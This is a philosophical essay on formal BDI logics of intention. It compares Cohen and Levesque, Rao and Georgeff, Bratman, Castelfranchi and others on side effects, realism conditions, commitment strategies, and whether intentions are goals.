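The next five axioms concern action and self-knowledge. Here does(e) means that the agent does e next, on every branch, and φ can be any sentence at all:

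- AI3: INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)
- AI4: INTEND(φ) → BEL(INTEND(φ))
- AI5: GOAL(φ) → BEL(GOAL(φ))
- AI6: INTEND(φ) → GOAL(INTEND(φ))
- AI7: done(e) → BEL(done(e))

AI3 applies only to a single basic action that the agent intends to do next, and it guarantees that she will try, not that she will succeed. She may also do things she does not intend. Meyer and colleagues find AI3 rather strict, since an agent might reasonably put an intention off. This objection seems to me weaker than it looks, because an agent who is willing to wait does not intend to act at the very next moment. Under AI4 and AI5, agents are aware of their intentions and goals. Under AI7, they are aware of what they have just done, though not of whether it worked. AI6 requires an agent who intends something to also have the goal of intending it.

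Because agents in this logic believe every valid formula, they believe AI3. Together with AI4, this means that an agent who intends to do e next also believes that she will at least attempt it. This applies only to what she intends to do next, so Bratman's absent-minded cyclist can have his intention while the bookstore is still a mile away, but at the corner he cannot intend to turn while doubting that he will try.

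### The filling and the pain

Ruth believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. She intends to have the filling, but we would not say that she intends the pain. Philosophers call the pain a side effect, and a logic of intention should not imply that an agent intends every side effect she foresees.

The trees above would force Ruth to. There is pain on the Tuesday branch of i1, so if i1 were her only intention-accessible world, she would intend to be in pain. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by adding a second pair of worlds, in which the filling is painless:

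| World | Branches | Filling | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 (belief) | Tuesday, Thursday, neither | on Tuesday and Thursday | on Tuesday and Thursday |
| g1 (goal) | Tuesday, Thursday | on both | on both |
| g2 (goal) | Tuesday, Thursday | on both | on neither |
| i1 (intention) | Tuesday | yes | yes |
| i2 (intention) | Tuesday | yes | no |

Both conditions hold, since g1 is a sub-world of b1, i1 of g1, and i2 of g2. An agent intends whatever is true in all of her intention-accessible worlds. The filling happens in both i1 and i2, so Ruth intends it. She does not intend the pain, because it is missing from i2, and it isn't her goal either, because it is missing from g2. She still believes that the pain is coming and can act on that belief, for instance by taking a strong painkiller with her.

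The solution depends on g2, a world that Ruth believes to be impossible. A goal has to hold in every goal-accessible world, so adding g2 can only remove goals and cannot give Ruth an impossible one. This world represents the fact that a painless filling would also satisfy her. But the logic does not require g2. If a modeller leaves out g2 and i2, the agent wants and intends the pain, and every axiom still holds. Perhaps this is right, since someone could go to the dentist for the pain. The logic allows a distinction between what an agent intends and what she merely foresees, but it does not explain where the distinction comes from.

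Cohen and Levesque cannot add such a world, because realism requires every goal-accessible world to be belief-accessible. If Ruth believes that the filling will hurt, it hurts in all her goal-accessible worlds, so future pain is one of her achievement goals. They reply that it need not be a persistent goal. Suppose the dentist offers an injection and Ruth comes to believe that the filling will be painless. She then drops the goal of pain, although she believes neither that she has achieved it nor that it is impossible. This shows that she was not committed to the pain and so did not intend it.

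This answer is attractive because it ties the difference between an intended result and a side effect to what the agent would do if one could occur without the other. Rao and Georgeff object that it fails for a patient who never stops believing that the pain will come. She keeps the goal of pain for as long as she keeps the goal of the filling, and gives up both when the filling is done, believing that she has had both. Her goal of pain therefore passes the test for persistence, even though her attitude to pain is the same as that of the patient who is offered an injection. I think the objection succeeds, because whether Ruth intends the pain should not depend on whether a dentist happens to change her belief that it will come.

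In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, an agent still intends every logical consequence of what it intends. If q follows from p by logic alone, adding more worlds can't produce one where p is true and q is false. Anyone who intends a filling therefore also intends "a filling or a flood". Similarly, an agent who intends p and intends "if p then q" also intends q. Rao and Georgeff mention a partial remedy of changing the semantics and giving up the rules that produce these results.

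*A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) takes a similar approach. Its model directly lists the propositions an agent intends, instead of deriving them from a set of worlds. But its conditions together make it impossible for any agent to intend anything. One condition is that if an agent intends p and believes that p and q have the same truth value, she intends q. Another is that she must believe that whatever she intends is false at present and that some branch leads to it. Suppose Ruth intends that her tooth be filled. She believes that this is false now and that "one plus one is three" is also false, so she believes that the two have the same truth value. She must then intend that one plus one be three, but no branch leads to that. The contradiction would disappear if the first condition required her to believe that p and q have the same truth value at all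 future times, not just now.

### Strong, weak and original realism

Cohen and Levesque's realism and Rao and Georgeff's strong realism both stop an agent from pursuing what she thinks impossible. Realism makes everything she believes one of her goals, while strong realism requires her to believe that each of her goals is possible. (Meyer and colleagues instead use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition.) Rao and Georgeff later added weak realism, which requires only that an agent not believe her goals to be impossible.

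The three are easiest to compare without the trees. Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, states them as relations between sets of worlds, with the sentence in a goal or intention read as saying that something is achievable. B and G are the belief-accessible and goal-accessible worlds:

| | Realism | Strong realism | Weak realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the sets | G ⊆ B | B ⊆ G | B and G share at least one world |
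| Axiom | BEL(p) → GOAL(p) | GOAL(p) → BEL(p) | GOAL(p) → not BEL(not-p) |
| Must the agent have as goals all the things she believes? | yes | no | no |
| May she pursue something that she isn't sure is possible? | yes | no | yes |
| May she want the filling without wanting the pain? | no | yes | yes |

The fourth row gives the main argument against strong realism. Suppose Ruth doesn't know whether the dentist has any appointments left this week. One of her belief-accessible worlds has a free appointment, and in another the week is full. Strong realism requires the second world to have a goal-accessible sub-world, which can't contain an appointment this week either. So she cannot have being seen this week as a goal, and by AI2 she cannot intend it, even though a sensible person would ring up and try for an appointment.

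Bratman's asymmetry thesis is that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will. In a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their logic captures only a weak form of the thesis, although it solves all the side-effect problems. Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis better but does not solve all the side-effect problems. Nine conditions extend the thesis to every pairing of belief, desire and intention. Fasli reports that strong realism violates three of them, the original realism violates a different three, and weak realism satisfies all nine.

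In 1995 Rao and Georgeff held that there need not be a single correct set of axioms for all interesting BDI agents, and they did not adopt weak realism for every agent. Either of two sets of worlds can contain the other, or the two can overlap or have nothing in common, and the trees in them can also be related in several ways. Rao and Georgeff count twelve systems that combine these possibilities, from which a designer should choose according to the application. According to Fasli, a program that controls air traffic should be cautious and adopt only intentions that it believes to be achievable, which suits strong realism, whereas a program that trades on a stock exchange has to take risks. Fasli adds four systems for such "bold" agents. *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1998) treats BDI logic as a family of logics rather than a single theory.

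The choice also affects the relation between intentions and goals. When strong realism is applied throughout, an agent who intends an option also has it as a goal. Under weak realism, intending p implies only that she does not have not-p as a goal, so she may intend p without having p as a goal. AI2 is therefore not a feature of every BDI logic that Rao and Georgeff put forward.

### Three ways of keeping an intention

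None of the conditions so far determines how long an intention lasts. Cohen and Levesque included persistence in the definition of intention. Rao and Georgeff treat it separately, as a commitment strategy, so that agents can have the same kind of intention but differ in how readily they give it up. They formalise three strategies. In the axioms below, Ip abbreviates INTEND(inevitable(eventually p)), and "x UNTIL y" means that x stays true until y becomes true, or forever if y never does.

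A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until she believes that she has achieved it:

AI9a: Ip → inevitable(Ip UNTIL BEL(p)).

A courier might intend to deliver a parcel to a house that the council has since demolished. AI1 and AI2 require her to believe that delivery is an option for as long as she intends to make it, so she can't keep the intention and also accept that the house is gone. This explains why Rao and Georgeff, in 1995, describe a blindly committed agent as one that refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

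A single-minded agent may also drop an intention when she no longer believes that success is an option:

AI9b: Ip → inevitable(Ip UNTIL (BEL(p) or not BEL(optional(eventually p)))).

Rao and Georgeff's example is a program that decides the order in which aircraft land at an airport. Once it has worked out a sequence, it keeps to it until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still arrive on time, the program does not start again. Under classical decision theory, it would recalculate the whole sequence.

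An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while it remains one of her goals:

AI9c: Ip → inevitable(Ip UNTIL (BEL(p) or not GOAL(optional(eventually p)))).

Suppose someone intends to learn the cello, then stops caring about playing it but still believes she could learn. A single-minded agent in her position would have to keep practising, while an open-minded one can stop. The open-minded agent can also stop whenever the single-minded agent can, because under AI1 she cannot keep as a goal an option she no longer believes in. How firmly she is committed therefore depends on how stable her goals are, and the axiom doesn't limit how often they change.

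Agents can combine the strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent who is open-minded about her ends and single-minded about the means to them. She may give up wanting to visit her sister in Leeds, but once she has decided to go by train she does not reconsider going by coach. They also match two of Cohen and Levesque's agents to agents in this scheme whose beliefs are always true. The "fanatically" committed agent, who drops a goal only when she believes it achieved or impossible, corresponds to a single-minded one, and the agent who holds a goal relative to a reason corresponds to an open-minded one.

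### Succeeding without doing anything

Rao and Georgeff's first theorem, about agents who follow these strategies, relies on a further axiom, AI8, under which no intention lasts for ever. A blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that she has achieved what she intends, because she must drop the intention eventually (AI8) and can drop it only once she believes this (AI9a). A single-minded agent will reach the same belief if sheks believing until then that success is an option, and an open-minded agent will if she keeps it as a goal until then. Under the second theorem, if the agent's beliefs are also always true, she will actually succeed.

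Singh's objection to Cohen and Levesque applies here too. If a blindly committed agent who is never wrong intends that Kohl be on top of Mount Everest, Kohl will get there without anyone doing anything. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the theorems don't use AI3, the only axiom that connects intention with action, so the result is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They add that the extra conditions for single-minded and open-minded agents have to hold in the real world, where the agent cannot enforce them.

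Rao and Georgeff's third theorem concerns a single-minded agent who at every moment intends some basic action and carries it out. She also preserves her beliefs while acting, so if she believed that a result could follow from an action, she still believes in that result after acting. Such an agent will come to believe that she has achieved what she intended, and if her beliefs are true, she will have achieved it. Since she can believe this theorem too, she knows that her success depends on her continuing to act. She therefore has no reason to drop an intention merely because she expects it to succeed. Drew McDermott called that mistake the "Little Nell" problem in 1982.

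The drawback is the assumption about beliefs, which Rao and Georgeff think reasonable "in a world free of surprises". In such a world, the commitment strategies hardly differ in practice as long as the agent's goals stay the same, because the agent learns nothing that would be a reason to give up. For example, the courier finds the house standing, and the aircraft arrive on time.

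## Why are intentions treated as goals, and is that right?

Cohen and Levesque define intentions as a kind of persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff connect intentions to goals with an axiom, AI2, that some of their own systems leave out. Neither the definition nor the axiom explains why anyone would expect intentions to be goals, and the reasons for expecting this come from what intentions do.

Suppose Ruth intends to have her lawn watered by this evening. If the ground is still dry at nightfall, she has failed, and her intention alone determines what counts as failure. In *Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention*, Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier compare beliefs to declarative sentences, and desires and intentions to imperative ones. A belief is satisfied if it fits the world as it is, whereas an intention is satisfied only if the world changes to fit it.

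People who intend something also look for means to achieve it. Bratman uses this to distinguish what someone intends from what he merely expects. A man who intends to run a marathon knows that he will wear down his sneakers. He works out how to reach the track by nine, but he doesn't look for ways to wear them down, which is a sign that he doesn't intend to. Planning software likewise takes an end as input and searches for actions that lead to it. Course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) label this input "goal/intention to achieve", as if the two words were interchangeable.

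Finally, people usually form intentions by choosing among things they want. In Toyoshima and colleagues' example, John is cold and wants to be warm, but he may also want to save energy. Once he intends to switch on the heater, he has decided between these desires, and it seems natural to say that he has chosen one of his goals.

But John wanted to be warm, not to press the button, even though he intends to press it. Anyone who classes intentions as goals has to say whether his goal is to press the button or to be warm.

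### Castelfranchi's two layers

In *Intentions in the Light of Goals* (2014), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi describes an intention as a goal structure with two layers, the action to be done and the outcome that motivates it. He thinks both are goals, so an intention can fail in two ways. Suppose Ruth decides to use the sprinkler to water the lawn. If the tap is stuck, she fails to do what she intended. If the sprinkler runs all evening but soaks only the path, she has done what she intended, but the lawn is still dry.

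In *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) use "goal" more broadly than most BDI work does. They define a goal as an anticipatory internal representation of a state of the world that has the potential and the function of directing an agent's behaviour towards that state. They take the idea from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. If an agent's behaviour serves an end that the agent does not represent, that end is not a goal under this definition. A goal must be able to influence behaviour, but it need not be doing so now.

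Desires are one kind of goal in this sense, and Castelfranchi denies that every intention begins with a desire. For example, Ruth might intend to water the lawn only because her landlord has told her to. The 2006 scheme distinguishes desires from other goals less sharply, because Paglieri and Castelfranchi equate desires with active goals, the first stage in the process that leads to an intention.

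### How beliefs turn a goal into an intention

In the scheme, a goal passes through four stages, and the agent's beliefs determine whether it reaches the next one:

| Stage | The goal becomes | Relevant beliefs | Ruth's lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | active | beliefs that trigger the goal, or that meet a condition attached to it | she sees that the grass is brown |
| Evaluation | pursuable | no belief that the goal is already achieved, will come about by itself or is impossible | she does not believe that rain is coming |
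| Deliberation | chosen | beliefs about cost, conflicts with other goals, value and urgency | watering is cheap, and nothing else she wants to do this evening matters more |
| Checking | executive | beliefs about means, her own competence and outside conditions | the hose reaches and she knows how to set up the sprinkler |

Most of these tests require only that the agent lack a certain belief. Ruth need not believe that she can get the lawn watered, as long as she doesn't believe that she can't. Weak realism has the same requirement.

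Deliberation is the most complicated stage because goals can conflict in several ways. Two goals may be logically incompatible, or may compete for the same resources, such as Ruth's evening. They may also be alternative means to one end, so pursuing both is unnecessary. The agent then compares how much each goal matters to her and how soon it will expire. If Ruth also wants to swim and the pool closes at six, she may swim first, even though she cares more about the lawn.

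An intention is then a compound of goals and a belief. Write C-GOAL for a chosen goal and E-GOAL for an executive one. An agent has a future-directed intention that p if and only if, for some action A,

C-GOAL(p) and C-GOAL(A) and BEL(A is a means to p).

A present-directed intention, which concerns what the agent is doing now, requires E-GOAL(A) instead of C-GOAL(A). The action may still be unspecified, as when someone intends to do whatever is necessary.

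Paglieri and Castelfranchi call their view of intentions molecular. They agree with Bratman that intentions are distinctive states of mind, but they think intentions consist of goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman treats them as basic states that are not made up of others. *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (Castelfranchi and Paglieri, 2007) presents the account as explaining both what an intention is and how it comes about. This is an advantage over the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, which explain little about how an agent arrives at her goals.

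Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe the agent as intending the action in view of the end, but the formula doesn't require her to have chosen A for the sake of p. It also doesn't specify how long she will keep to her choice. They claim that their theory accounts for the inertia of intentions, yet they list commitment and inertia among the problems they are still working on.

*A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) uses a logic to define intention as a similar compound. An agent intends p if p is a possible goal that she does not believe she has achieved, and she has adopted a plan that would bring p about and that she believes she can carry out. A goal is whatever holds in all of the most desirable worlds.

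They also require every listed result of a plan the agent adopts to be one of her goals. This seems too strong, because an intention may need a goal, but not everything it brings about is a goal. If the entry for having a tooth filled lists pain among its results, Ruth can adopt the plan only if she is in pain in all of her most desirable worlds.

### Two targets

Bratman uses a video game to argue that a person can aim at something without intending it. He is arguing against what he calls the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. According to *Contrastive Intentions*, the view is attractive because it strikes many people as obvious and because it seems to follow from two plausible claims: that we choose to do whatever we do intentionally, and that choosing to do something involves forming an intention to do it.

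In the game, a skilled player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he hits the target in the way he was trying to. He has hit it intentionally. Next he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He has still hit target 1 intentionally.

In the final version, the player knows that the two games are linked. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but if both missiles are about to hit, the machines shut down. He decides to try for both anyway. This can be sensible. If each missile independently has a 30 per cent chance of being on course, playing both games raises his chance of the reward from 30 to 42 per cent, with a 9 per cent chance of a shutdown.

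He hits target 1, again through skill. According to the Simple View, he must have intended to hit it. Since he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew that he could not hit both, so having both intentions would violate Bratman's requirement of strong consistency. The Simple View therefore implies that he is irrational, although his strategy is reasonable. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target.

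The player did intend something, perhaps to try to hit each target, or to hit one of the two. Bratman says that hitting target 1 was in the "motivational potential" of this intention, meaning that the player could hit it intentionally while carrying out the intention.

### Replies on behalf of the Simple View

Bratman considers several replies that a defender of the Simple View might give. One is that the demand for consistency applies only to plans for the future, not to what someone intends to do now. Bratman answers that the games may be part of the player's plan for the day, which still has to be consistent once he starts playing. He adds that we do not allow people to be less consistent in their beliefs about the present than in those about the future.

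Another reply is that the reward gives the player a good reason to break the rule. Some philosophers go further and use the case to argue against the rule itself, since intending two incompatible ends seems to improve the player's chances. Bratman answers that trying for each target is enough to get those better odds, so the player gains nothing by also intending to hit each one.

A defender might instead say that he intentionally hit one of the two targets, but did not intentionally hit target 1. This would be right if he had fired a single shot at two targets close together. But he watches target 1, corrects his aim by it, and stops trying because he sees he has hit it.

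The argument depends most on the distinction between trying and intending. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and this seems even more true of intending. If the player does everything he can to hit target 1, it isn't obvious what more he would need to intend to hit it.

Bratman answers that an intention also limits the agent's other plans. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would have to rule out anything incompatible with hitting it, including hitting target 2. He hasn't ruled out hitting target 2, because he is trying to hit it. This seems a good answer, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that intentions play this role in planning. *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the more basic assumption that intending is a plan-like mental state. On that view, someone who acts with an intention either does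 the thing intentionally or tries and fails, and the two cases have no state of intention in common. There would then be no such state to classify as a goal.

### What the player's goals are

If a goal is whatever someone is aiming at, the player has two goals that he does not intend to achieve. But this does not settle whether all intentions are goals. Even if he intends only to try for each target, he can succeed or fail at trying, and he picks up the controls in order to try.

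The BDI logics use "goal" more narrowly. Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, the player cannot have both hits as goals, because he believes that they cannot both happen. In Rao and Georgeff's trees, the hits can lie on different branches, so he can have the goal that each hit be an option. But neither logic can represent him as having two incompatible outcomes as goals, even though he is trying to achieve each of them.

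Paglieri and Castelfranchi's formula has the opposite problem. Read literally, it counts a goal that conflicts with another as chosen unless the agent prefers the other. The player likes the two targets equally, so hitting each one counts as a chosen goal. He has also chosen to aim at each target and regards aiming as the means of hitting it, so by the formula he intends to hit both.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi presumably mean that an agent picks one of two equal goals, but none of the beliefs in their scheme explains how she picks. Bratman argued that intention is a separate attitude partly on the basis of such choices.

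### Intentions without goals in the formalism

Some formal theories of intention depart further from the earlier logics. In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) observe that other authors had all used normal modal logics, in which an agent intends whatever is true throughout a set of worlds. They argue that their alternative gives a much simpler model of intention and captures properties that earlier work had not addressed. One advantage is that an agent who intends a filling need not also intend "a filling or a flood". This changes how the logic interprets intentions, but an agent can still intend an outcome such as a filled tooth.

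Yoav Shoham's proposal in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009) has more direct consequences for goals. He imagines a planner that adds entries to two databases, one of beliefs and one of intentions. An intention is a pair (a, t), which means that the agent will do action a at time t. He treats the planner as a black box and asks only how the two databases can remain consistent as new entries arrive. van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, report his three conditions:

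- If one intended action immediately follows another, the results of the earlier action must not conflict with the preconditions of the later one.
- An agent who intends an action does not believe that its preconditions are false.
- An agent who intends an action believes that its results will come about.

The conditions are deliberately optimistic. Ruth can enter "take the 9:10 train to Leeds on Saturday" without knowing whether any seats are left, as long as she doesn't believe the train is full. She can then plan lunch in Leeds, assuming she will be there.

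van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, explain why the times matter. They say that logics in the tradition of Cohen and Levesque typically treat intention as commitment towards a goal, and that this covers only one dimension of commitment. Their household robot, Bobby, has to serve dinner at seven. It puts off buying the ingredients to keep its schedule free, an open bridge delays it, and it reaches the shop just after closing time. Bobby had not given up on dinner, but it had scheduled the shopping badly.

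### Which intentions fit together

In 2010 Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham turned the proposal into a logic. They counted a set of intentions as coherent with the agent's beliefs if the preconditions of all the intended actions hold on at least one possible path into the future. Van Zee and Doder show that this test is too weak. Suppose an agent intends to attend a workshop at time 0 and a conference at time 1, but can afford only one of them. On the path where it stays at home at time 0, it has enough money for the workshop at time 0 and still has enough for the conference at time 1. The preconditions of both actions hold on this path, so the agent passes the test although it cannot do both. Van Zee and Doder fix this by giving sequences of actions their own preconditions. The agent never has the money for "the workshop and then the conference", so the two intentions are not coherent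 with its beliefs.

Their logic also distinguishes strong beliefs, which do not depend on what the agent intends, from weak beliefs, which include what will follow if it carries out its intentions. The distinction solves McDermott's Little Nell problem, named after a heroine tied to a railway track. Her rescuer, Dudley, expects his plan to succeed, concludes that she is in no danger, and drops the plan. If he plans using only his strong beliefs, he does not count on the rescue succeeding, so he has no such reason to drop it.

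### Where the goals went

The logic has no symbol for goals, but van Zee and colleagues need the word to explain their main example. They say that Bobby has the goal of buying groceries in the morning and cleaning equipment in the afternoon, which the formalism represents as (food, 0) and (equip, 1). The reasons for choosing these actions belong to the planner, and the theory doesn't describe how the planner works. A calendar similarly shows what someone is doing on Tuesday at ten but not why. Shoham later developed his ideas with two colleagues in a calendar application, Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.

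In Castelfranchi's terms, the intention database stores the action but not the outcome that motivates it. The agent believes its actions will have certain results, but nothing marks any of these results as the reason for acting.

This matters when circumstances change. Suppose Ruth's database contains an intention to buy milk at the corner shop at half past nine. If she learns the shop is shut, she has to drop the intention, because she now believes its precondition is false. Nothing in the database leads her to try the supermarket instead.

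Suppose instead that the shop is open but a neighbour gives her two pints of milk at nine. She can still buy milk at half past, so her intentions and beliefs remain coherent. Under one of van Zee and Doder's revision rules, an agent keeps all her intentions if they are coherent with what she has learned, so she still intends to buy milk that she doesn't need. She can use the rules to work out that a trip has become impossible, but not that it has become pointless.

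In a stranger example from Van Zee and colleagues, Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, but believes it has too little money for both. The plan may still be coherent if Bobby can rob a bank at time 1. If that is the only way to buy both, the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even if Bobby wants above all to avoid this. Coherence by itself concerns only what is possible, not what Bobby wants.

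Van Zee and colleagues say they left goals out deliberately, though they call them "clearly central to the revision problem". Information about goals would let an agent replace a failed intention instead of just discarding it. But they worry that adding goals would blur the division between planner and database, because the databases would take over part of the planning. So the database view shows that a logic can describe part of what intentions do without mentioning goals, as long as a planner supplies the purposes, but it does not show that an agent can have intentions without goals.

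### An intention that is not a goal

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, also deny that intentions are always goals, but for a different reason. They object that BDI models treat desires and intentions as independent attitudes that the agent fixes in advance and only later checks for consistency. In their logic, they instead derive desires, goals and intentions from ranked lists of outcomes acceptable to the agent. They prove that computing these attitudes takes time proportional to the size of the problem.

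In one example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. Her first choice is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home. All three outcomes are desires. Her goal is the one she most prefers, and her intention is the best one that does not conflict with her beliefs. Her obligations come from separate rules, which can also contain ranked alternatives. For example, a driver must not cause damage, but if he does, he must pay compensation. Alice's "social intention" is the best outcome that conflicts with neither her beliefs nor her obligations.

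| Situation | Goal | Intention | Social intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is at home | visit John | visit John | visit John |
| John is away | visit John | visit her parents | visit her parents |
| John is confined to his home and the law forbids visits | visit John | visit John | visit her parents |

When John is away, Alice's intention is not her goal. This logic allows goals that can't be achieved, whereas most BDI work requires an agent to check her beliefs before counting something as a goal.

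The logic can also give an agent an intention that she would have rejected. Suppose Ruth would like her bedroom window open for air or, failing that, a fan. She would also like the window shut to keep out noise or, failing that, earplugs. Quiet matters more to her than air, but the window is jammed open. By the reasoning that Governatori and colleagues apply to two conflicting lists, she intends to use earplugs and intends the window to be open. They remark, correctly, that an agent in this position is sure to succeed, but Ruth can do nothing about the window and would rather have it shut. Cohen and Levesque would not count the open window as something she intends, because they require an agent to believe that what she intends is not yet the case.

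### The senses in which intentions are goals

Governatori and colleagues use "goal" for the outcome an agent most prefers, so not every intention is a goal in their sense. But they also call desires, goals and intentions "goal-like attitudes", and Alice can succeed or fail at visiting her parents. The visit is a goal in Castelfranchi's sense, because she represents it and the representation can direct what she does.

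Intentions are goals in that sense. This includes the player's intention to try for each target, John's intention to press the button, and the entry (food, 0) in Bobby's database, if the entry directs what Bobby does. The claim is false if "goal" means a desire, since John need not want to press a button and Ruth may water the lawn only because her landlord told her to. It is also false if a goal must be a purpose beyond the action itself, because someone can intend to hum a tune just to hum it. Even in Castelfranchi's sense, not every goal is an intention, since the player has hitting each target as a goal but intends neither hit.

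## Can BDI logics describe an agent that has no goals?

An agent that has intentions has goals, at least in Castelfranchi's broad sense, but it doesn't follow that everything a BDI logic can describe has goals. A weather station, for example, might be designed to form beliefs about the future but not to prefer one future to another. At ten in the evening on its last night of service, it has stored the day's readings and worked out what to expect by morning. At six it will print its last forecast, and after that it will do nothing. One might expect a logic for agents in general to be able to describe this station as having no goals.

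Neither Cohen and Levesque's logic nor Rao and Georgeff's allows the simplest description of an agent with no goals, in which GOAL(φ) is false for every sentence φ. GOAL(φ) holds when φ holds in all the goal-accessible worlds. A logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", holds in every possible world, so it is a goal no matter which worlds are goal-accessible. Both logics include this as a rule called necessitation: if φ is a logical truth, so is GOAL(φ). Rao and Georgeff openly accept that their agents believe all logical truths, intend them all, and have them all as goals.

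Giving the station no goal-accessible worlds, on the grounds that it isn't aiming for any, makes matters worse. GOAL(φ) is false only if φ is false in some goal-accessible world. If there are no such worlds, GOAL(φ) is true for every φ, so the station has every proposition as a goal, including "it rains at midnight", "it does not rain at midnight", and the contradiction that it both does and doesn't.

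Both logics exclude this case by requiring at least one goal-accessible world. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, this already follows from other conditions, because the agent has at least one belief-accessible world and each of those has a goal-accessible sub-world. Cohen and Levesque have to stipulate it, because their goal-accessible worlds are a subset of the belief-accessible worlds, and a subset can be empty. In their version of Cohen and Levesque's logic, Meyer and colleagues list the requirement for beliefs but not for preferences. Taken literally, their conditions allow an agent whose achievement goals include every sentence she believes to be false.

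Adding goal-accessible worlds therefore removes goals, so we give the station as few goals as possible by making as many worlds goal-accessible as the logic permits.

### The sunrise

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, realism sets the limit. Every goal-accessible world must also be belief-accessible, so the largest possible set of goal-accessible worlds is the whole set of belief-accessible ones. Suppose the station considers two time lines possible:

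| Time line | Midnight | Six o'clock | Seven o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | rain | it prints the forecast | the sun is up |
| h2 | dry | it prints the forecast | the sun is up |

If both lines are also goal-accessible, GOAL(φ) is true exactly when BEL(φ) is. The station has then not singled out any of the futures it considers possible, which is as close as this logic comes to describing an agent that prefers nothing. None of the papers contains this model, but it meets the constraints on beliefs and goals that Creel lists. Creel also reports a similar model by Singh, in which a single time line is the only belief-accessible world and the only goal-accessible one.

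At ten o'clock the sun is down, the station believes that it is down, and on both lines it will be up later. That is all an achievement goal requires, so the station has the sunrise as an achievement goal. The sunrise is also a persistent goal if the station goes on expecting it until its sensors register that the sun is up. The station then drops the goal only when it comes to believe that the sun is up, which is one of Cohen and Levesque's two conditions for dropping a persistent goal. By their definitions, the station is therefore committed to the sun's coming up, even though it has no preferences.

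Rao and Georgeff objected in 1991 that realism forces agents to adopt inevitable facts, such as the sunrise and the roundness of the earth, as goals. They were concerned with agents in general, including those with many real preferences. The problem is more serious for the weather station, because its only goals are inevitable facts.

The definition of an achievement goal excludes logical truths, because the agent never believes them to be false. Herzig and Lorini also see it as an advantage of definitions of this kind that no agent has to intend a logical truth. But the definition includes the sunrise, because it hasn't happened yet. The earlier definition of a non-trivial goal, as a goal that the agent does not already believe, excludes both logical truths and the sunrise. The station believes that the sun will be up later, so its goal that the sun will be up later is trivial. Since its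 goals and its beliefs are the same sentences, it has no non-trivial goals.

### Taking one world away

Now remove h2 from the goal-accessible worlds and leave the station's beliefs alone.

| Sentence at ten o'clock | Does the station believe it? | Is it a goal with h1 and h2? | Is it a goal with h1 only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun will be up later | yes | yes | yes |
| It will rain later | no | no | yes |
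| It will stay dry | no | no | no |

Rain is now an achievement goal, and "it will rain later" is a non-trivial one, although the readings, the program and the printer have not changed.

The same thing happens whenever a modeller removes a world, so long as some sentence is true in all the remaining goal-accessible worlds and false in the removed one. So in Cohen and Levesque's logic, having a non-trivial goal means excluding a future that the agent considers possible. This is a reasonable minimal account of preference.

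The test has to be applied to a sentence that states the agent's goal accurately. If a greenhouse is at eighteen degrees and its controller registers this, the goal that it be at eighteen degrees is trivial, even though keeping it there is the controller's whole job. The goal that it stay at eighteen degrees need not be trivial. Herzig and Lorini define a maintenance intention along these lines, as a belief that p together with an intention that p be true from now on.

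### Predicting an action and intending it

The station expects to print at six. Under Cohen and Levesque's INTEND1, an agent intends an action if she has a persistent goal of having done it just after believing that she was about to. The station has not done this yet and believes that it hasn't. On both lines, it will have done this just after six. It keeps the goal until then, and gives it up when it believes that it has printed. The station therefore intends to print under this definition, but only because it correctly predicts what it is going to do.

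The argument doesn't depend on the station's lack of preferences, and its conclusion seems less harmless for an agent that has them. Suppose Ruth has hay fever and is walking past a field in June. She is certain that she will sneeze within the minute and that she will feel it coming, and she very much wants not to sneeze. She sneezes on every line she considers possible, so by realism she sneezes on every line she has chosen, and by the same steps she intends to sneeze.

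A defender could reply that a sneeze happens to Ruth and isn't something she does, so in the logic she would not be the agent of the event. But the logic takes the agent of each event as given. The reply therefore relies on a distinction between doing something and having it happen to you, which one might have hoped a theory of intention would help explain.

Similarly, the agent in Singh's model has only one chosen future, which is also the only one it believes possible, so it already expects to perform the sequence of actions it intends.

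Creel et al. come closer to excluding the station with their revised definitions, which require an agent to intend an action together with an outcome. They argue that agents should intend actions for the sake of something they desire. In the formal definition, however, an outcome is just a set of time lines, and the modeller fixes in advance which sets count as outcomes. If the set consisting of h1 and h2 counts as one, the station has a weak intention to print all night and a strong one just before six. To prevent this, the modeller has to leave out every outcome that covers both lines, which means deciding beforehand that the station desires none of them.

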